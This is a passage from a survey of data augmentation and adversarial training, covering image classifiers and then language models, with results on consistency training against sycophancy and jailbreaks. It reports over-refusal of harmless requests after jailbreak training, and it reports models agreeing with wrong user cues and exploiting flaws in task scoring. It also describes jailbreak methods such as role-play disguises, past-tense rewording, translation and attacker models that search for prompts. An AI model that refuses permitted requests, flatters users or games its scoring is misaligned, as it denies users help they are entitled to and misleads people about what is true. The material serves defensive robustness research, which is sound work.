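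The table also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. AutoAugment and TrivialAugment raised the peak on ResNet-18 and lowered it on the narrow network, because adversarial training already uses much of a network's capacity. The best square for Cutout was 8 by 8 pixels on the narrow network and 20 by 20 on ResNet-18. Huang and colleagues used another small network, ResNet-20, and found that mixup, Cutout and CutMix all lowered robust accuracy.

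The choice of attack also caused confusion. An earlier study, which tested with a ten-step gradient attack, had reported that AutoAugment greatly improved robustness. When Li and Spratling repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, most of the gain disappeared. On the narrow network, AutoAugment gave more robustness than mirroring and crops against the ten-step attack, but less against AutoAttack.

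Later work supports using varied augmentations. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested RandAugment's operations one at a time on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have few images. Only contrast improved robustness on its own. Three other operations clearly lowered it when used alone, but keeping them in the full set still helped.

There are also ways to limit the harm from strong alterations. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on strongly and mildly altered copies together, so that the network also learns from images similar to the test images. *AROID* (2023) trains a second network to choose alterations for each image that are varied and hard, but not too hard.

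### Millions of generated images

Image-generating networks have brought larger gains than any policy of crops and colour changes. A generator learns from the CIFAR-10 training photographs and then produces new pictures of horses, trucks and the other classes. RobustBench lists such entries as using no extra data. Its CIFAR-10 ranking for a budget of 8/255 includes several networks with the same design as the one in Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix experiment:

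| Additional training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CutMix and weight averaging) | 2021 | 86.1% | 57.5% |
| 500,000 web images, labelled by a classifier | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| 20 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 92.4% | 67.3% |

The figure for CutMix comes from Rebuffi and colleagues' own test, which is about as strong as AutoAttack. The last two rows suggest that the quality of the generated images matters more than their number, although the training methods also differed in other ways.

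The highest entry on RobustBench, from 2024, used 300 million generated images and a larger network, and reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. On the same list, Mądry and colleagues' method has 44.0% robust and 87.1% clean accuracy, while an ordinary network has 0% and 94.8%. So the loss of clean accuracy, long the main objection to adversarial training, has almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. But under attack, the best network still misclassifies about a fifth of the images it otherwise recognises.

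Some of the remaining failures may be impossible to remove. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some attacks within the budget also fool people. These attacks change what the picture shows, so the original label is no longer correct.

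### Adversarial examples as ordinary augmentation

Adversarial examples can also raise accuracy on unattacked images, which is the usual purpose of augmentation. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a small gain of this kind on MNIST, but adversarial training usually lowered accuracy on clean colour photographs. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, a method that avoids this loss.

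AdvProp changes batch normalisation, a step that many networks use to keep their internal responses on a steady scale. For each feature, the network subtracts the average over the current batch and divides by the spread. Clean and adversarial images produce different averages and spreads, so a shared normalisation suits neither. AdvProp therefore uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, but trains all other weights on both. After training, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

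AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points and cut its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by 6.5 points. The method is designed for ordinary and corrupted images, so these gains do not imply resistance to attack. They suggest that the earlier losses in accuracy came partly from normalising clean and adversarial images together and not from the adversarial examples themselves.

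*AugMax* (2021) combines random and worst-case choices in a single alteration. Like AugMix, it blends random chains of operations, but it searches for blending proportions that raise the network's loss. The search adjusts only a few numbers per image, so the result stays a plausible blend of altered photographs. In the paper's plot of CIFAR-10 image features, AugMix spread each class over a wider region, while pixel attacks pushed the images into a narrow band near the borders between classes. AugMax aims to prepare networks for unknown distribution shifts by making copies that are both varied and difficult.

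### Can augmentation alone resist attacks?

Adversarial training still takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so a policy that resisted attacks without it would be valuable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, propose such a method, the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA). It works in two stages:

1. A generating network learns to add a pattern of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) to each image so that a classifier makes errors. The classifier has random weights, which the program draws afresh for every pass through the data, so the generator cannot specialise in one network.
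2. The program freezes the generator and uses it to alter the training images of the final network, together with other augmentations and softened labels, which give the correct class slightly less than 100%.

Combined with random erasing and AugMix, UAA reached 92.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% under a repeated gradient attack. Without the other augmentations, its robust accuracy was only 25.1%. Under the same repeated attack, ordinary training reached 0.4%, and the best of ten other augmentation methods reached 13.7%. Training with UAA took about 7 hours, and adversarial training took almost 11.

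The generator has learned to attack classifiers, so this augmentation is not random. The adversarial search moves to an earlier stage and needs to run only once. However, this loses the main strength of adversarial training, which is that the search follows the weaknesses of the network being trained.

The test itself may also be unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained network scored 49.0% under a one-step attack but 68.0% under a ten-step attack. If both attacks had the same budget, ten well-chosen steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the ten-step attack probably missed many damaging changes. On CIFAR-100, UAA also scored higher under the ten-step attack (30.5%) than under the one-step attack (19.5%). The researchers did not report results with AutoAttack.

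Softened labels raised RandAugment's accuracy under the one-step attack from 6.4% to 43.5%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to smoother borders between classes. Under the repeated attack, the same network scored only 22.1%. Part of the one-step gain may arise because softened labels make the gradient a worse guide for a single step, while a repeated attack can still find damaging changes.

A defence therefore needs an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and chooses an attack to suit it. On RobustBench, one defence from 2020 kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.4% under a combination of other attacks. The accuracy of another, from 2021, fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers used adversarial examples computed on a related network. Several defences listed there were published with clean accuracy around 90% but have robust accuracy below 2%.

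In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) tested augmentation without adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with mixup, CutMix, Cutout and other methods, and varied the share of altered images from 10% to 100%. Most earlier studies used a single share and always added classical alterations such as mirroring.

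Used alone, mixup and CutMix made the networks easier to attack than no augmentation did, and the effect generally grew with the share of altered images. Cutout made them slightly easier to attack. Rotation, colour changes and mirroring made the networks harder to attack, and so did combining these with the newer methods. The earlier gains credited to mixup or CutMix may therefore have come largely from the mirroring and colour changes used with them.

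Even the useful policies gave little protection. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used a budget of only 1/255 because a larger one would have hidden the differences between policies. The attacks still succeeded on roughly half or more of the CIFAR-10 images. Generated images gave at most a slight gain here, although they bring large gains within adversarial training. More varied data seems to improve robustness mainly when the network also trains on attacks.

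### Scale, unfamiliar inputs and human judgement

Very large training sets might make networks robust without special training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks used visible changes, such as coloured masks, common corruptions and drawings in place of photographs, rather than changes within a small pixel budget. For each network, they measured the share of initially correct classifications that became wrong after the change.

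A tenfold increase in training images lowered this share by 3.2 points on average, and a tenfold increase in network size lowered it by 13.4. At 3.2 points per tenfold increase, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the share by about 13.5 points, about as much as making the network ten times as large. The estimate for data may be too high, because networks trained on more images also tended to be larger. The largest DINOv2 network, which trained on a selected collection, had the best result, 10.3%. Networks trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well.

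Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on images covered with coloured geometric masks. The model became robust to new mask shapes but not to new colours, so here too the training protected only against similar alterations.

Networks in use also receive images of objects that belong to none of their classes, and should flag them as unfamiliar. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 methods for detecting such images on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in different ways. They measured the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

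Adversarially trained networks mostly had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary network, and among networks below the ordinary network's accuracy, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as accuracy fell. Policies such as mixup and CutMix raised accuracy above the ordinary network's, but detection declined slightly on average. The researchers found that these policies make a network's highest scores for familiar images more alike, so those scores overlap more with its scores for unfamiliar images. The decline depended strongly on the detector, so an engineer who needs to detect unfamiliar images has to test the trained network and the detector together.

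Adversarial training was also supposed to make networks classify images more like people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the classifiers labeled differently with high confidence, for instance one as a lion and the other as a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

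Each of the four classifiers agreed with individual people on 49% to 51% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another, while the majority view of other participants predicted those people's answers 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers' average has to be near 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair must match whatever a person answers. The lack of a clear winner among the four is more informative. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer test. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

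## Reworded prompts: the same method for language models

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and produces a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Like an image classifier, it can give different outputs for inputs that should have the same answer. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, the model may switch from C to B. Training on altered copies can reduce such failures, but it is harder to alter a text than an image while keeping its label correct.

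### Swapping and deleting words

Changing a pixel's red value from 120 to 121 makes no noticeable difference, but even a small change to the word "horse", such as to "pony" or "house", changes the meaning. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) therefore replaced words with synonyms from a thesaurus, favouring those close to a word's most common meaning.

*EDA* (2019) added three cruder operations, loosely based on image augmentation: inserting a synonym at a random place, swapping two words, and deleting each word with a fixed probability. All three can make the label wrong. Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" turns a negative review into a positive one. With a deletion probability of 10%, this happens in one copy out of ten. Swapping two words can turn "the horse kicked the farmer" into "the farmer kicked the horse". Long texts are safer because more of their words can change before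 the label becomes wrong.

Risky operations can still be useful, as random crops are for images. According to the survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), random swaps and deletions improved performance more than synonym replacement did, although synonyms are more likely to preserve the label. The results are worse when a network has to represent the exact meaning of a sentence. In one such test in *SDA* (2022), networks scored 76.6 without any word-level changes, 76.2 with punctuation inserted at random and 77.9 with punctuation inserted by rule. Deleting words or replacing them with synonyms also lowered the score.

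### Paraphrases

A paraphrase rewords a whole sentence and keeps its meaning. Back-translation makes paraphrases automatically by translating a sentence into another language and back. "How tall is the horse?" might become "What is the horse's height?" *AugGPT* (2023) uses a chatbot to write the paraphrases. Either method can lose a detail, so the original label is probably still correct, but not certainly.

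Paraphrases also show how much a model depends on wording. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three wordings of each maths problem, with 16 attempts at each. Before post-training, which adapts a general text predictor to particular tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B failed on at least one wording of 51% of the problems it could solve in some wording. After post-training, the figure was 6%. For another model, DSMath-7B, it fell only from 77% to 56%.

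Training directly on paraphrased questions helps too. In *RoParQ* (2025), it raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency score, which is based on how much accuracy varies between wordings, from 2.19 to 2.63. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used paraphrases chosen to be difficult for the model. The gain came mainly from the model failing less often on some wordings of a question, not from learning more facts.

### Small edits that change the label

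Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit 2,440 film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones positive, with no unnecessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. This is the reverse of paraphrasing, because the correct label changes while most of the words stay the same.

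These edits are meant to make misleading cues useless. In the original reviews, "horror" often appears with a negative label and "romantic" with a positive one. The editors did not change such words, so each appears equally often with both labels in the combined set. The table shows the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of text network, and of BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text.

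| Training reviews | LSTM, original / edited reviews | BERT, original / edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

The edited test reviews came from the same group of editors as the training reviews, which favours the last row. Reviews from other sources are a fairer test. On Amazon product reviews, BERT reached 85.1% when trained with the edited reviews and 80.0% when trained with the same number of original ones.

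Later results were less favourable. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that when networks were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, edited examples were no more useful than a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made the networks less robust. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains that a network learns the features that editors change and may not learn other valid ones. If editors mostly change adjectives, for example, their edits do little to teach the network to recognise sarcasm.

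Language models can now write the edits. By improving each edit over several rounds, *iFlip* (2026) changed labels successfully almost twice as often as methods that make one attempt. The benefit of training on such edits still varies. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on them generally improved robustness on one dataset. On another, it reduced robustness in English but improved it in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

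### Consistency training

The correct output of a chatbot can be several paragraphs long, so writing one for every training prompt takes a lot of work. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, avoid this by using the model's own replies:

1. Take a plain prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Record the model's reply.
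3. Add a cue, meaning irrelevant text that points to one answer, such as "I think the answer is B".
4. Train the model to give the recorded reply to the prompt with the cue.

If x is the plain prompt, T(x) the prompt with the cue and y₁, y₂, … the words of the recorded reply, the loss is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | T(x), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; w)

This is the usual loss on a derived sample, except that the label comes from the model. AugMix's consistency loss also compares the model's outputs on different versions of one input, but here the target is fixed before training. Chua and colleagues choose the suggested answer at random, so it is sometimes correct. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

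The test measured how much more often a model gives a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. Training GPT-3.5 on prompts with one type of cue reduced this difference from 23 to 3 percentage points on new questions with the same type of cue. Training it on plain prompts and its own replies to them reduced the difference only to 16 points. Training with cues also reduced the average difference across eight other kinds of bias, from 43 to 27 points.

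Chua and colleagues found that using 64 paraphrases of the cue reduced the other biases by 37%, while a single wording reduced them by 20%. The method hardly helped when the bias came from the order of two options, perhaps because the prompt then contains no extra text to ignore.

### Matching activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this method, reply matching, with a variant that matches the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each word. They first copied the activations from a plain prompt into the small model Gemma 2 2B while it processed the same prompt with a cue suggesting a wrong answer. This raised the rate at which the model avoided that answer from 49% to 86%.

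Activation matching trains the model to produce such activations itself. It minimises

‖h(T(x); w) − h(x; w₀)‖²

averaged over all layers and over the words after the cue, which both prompts share. Here h is the list of activations and w₀ the weights before training. Matching at every position made the model's behaviour erratic.

The next table gives the results for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, used here to check general knowledge.

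| Model | Avoids the suggested wrong answer: before / reply matching / activation matching | MMLU accuracy, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.7% / 64.0% | 61.0% / 61.6% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 80.0% / 82.4% | 76.9% / 78.7% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 74.0% / 73.3% | 65.9% / 66.0% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 79.5% / 80.1% | 81.4% / 82.3% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 89.2% / 86.7% | 90.3% / 89.1% / 87.8% |

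Both methods reduced sycophancy with little loss of knowledge. Training on the model's own replies mattered. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the much older GPT-3.5, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

### Manipulative prompts and refusals

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. Here the plain prompt is the harmful request stated directly, and the recorded reply is a refusal. They then measured how often the models answered disguised harmful requests and how often they answered harmless requests that look harmful.

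| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Reply matching | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Activation matching | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Reply matching | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

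Reply matching gave much better protection, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because both test sets contain requests that look suspicious. Each set has only about 100 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Other training settings reduced helpfulness less but also gave less protection.

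### When the model's own reply is wrong

Consistency training relies on the reply to the plain prompt being good. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens without this safeguard. They first trained models to give replies that were often sycophantic, even to plain prompts. Activation matching then raised sycophancy by 18.8 points on average. Reply matching raised it by 10.0 on average, although sycophancy fell in some runs. Both methods greatly reduced another fault, exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, so the effect depends on which behaviour the model already shows consistently.

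Training against one problem can also make another worse. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to reply calmly when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Jailbreaks then succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure.

Their results for jailbreak training were mixed. Reply matching reduced sycophancy by more than half, even though the training included no sycophancy cues, but it left the jailbreak success rate at 51%. Irpan and colleagues had reported a fall from 76% to 11% for the same model. The two groups' rates before training also differ, so they evidently used different prompts or judged the replies differently.

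### Correct cues and new positions

A user's suggestion is sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. They took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, then added a cue suggesting either the correct answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of cue about equally. The loss favours this result because a model can minimise it by ignoring every cue.

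The protection also depended on the cue's position in the prompt. All the training cues came before the question. With cues of similar strength, activation matching cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong-cue following by 82% when the cue came before the answer options, but by only 17% when it came after them. New wordings made little difference to the protection when the cue came before the options. Training prompts should therefore vary the cue's position as well as its wording, as Chua and colleagues did.

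### Sampled and searched prompts

Consistency training usually draws its cues from a prepared set, so it resembles random augmentation. Adversarial training instead searches for added text that makes the current model fail. This search is difficult because a small gradient step can't change one word into another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word prompt has about a million versions that differ in one word and almost half a trillion that differ in two.

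Researchers therefore often search among embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts words. These numbers can change slightly, as pixels can, though the result may not correspond to any real word. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) also gives more weight to the examples that are hardest for the model. Activation matching needs no such search. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the program computes the activations for the plain prompts once and stores them.

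Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that training on fixed replies leads a model to memorise surface wording. In their method, the model being trained writes a new reply to the altered prompt at each step. A frozen copy of the original model then calculates the probability of each word in that reply given the plain prompt, and training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities. Like adversarial training, this method responds to the model's current errors, but it does not search for new prompts.

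Across three models, the average rate of sycophantic answers was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after training with fixed replies and 8.1% after training with new ones. Fixed replies also lowered one model's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, a much larger drop than Irpan and colleagues had found. With new replies, the scores stayed within about 7 points of the original.

Han and colleagues then tested resistance to jailbreaks in two ways. On a fixed set of prompts, both methods kept the jailbreak success rate at 4% or less, compared with 32% to 38% before training. The team also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on about 12% of requests against Qwen3-4B trained with fixed replies, and on none against the version trained with new replies. The average for fixed replies is uncertain, since the abstract implies 13% and the results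 section gives 5%. Still, the two methods differed clearly only on prompts found by the attacking models.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request into the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to training sets that cover too few kinds of prompt. They therefore used a second model to generate many varied prompts and searched for damaging changes to each, which made models substantially more robust than earlier methods did.
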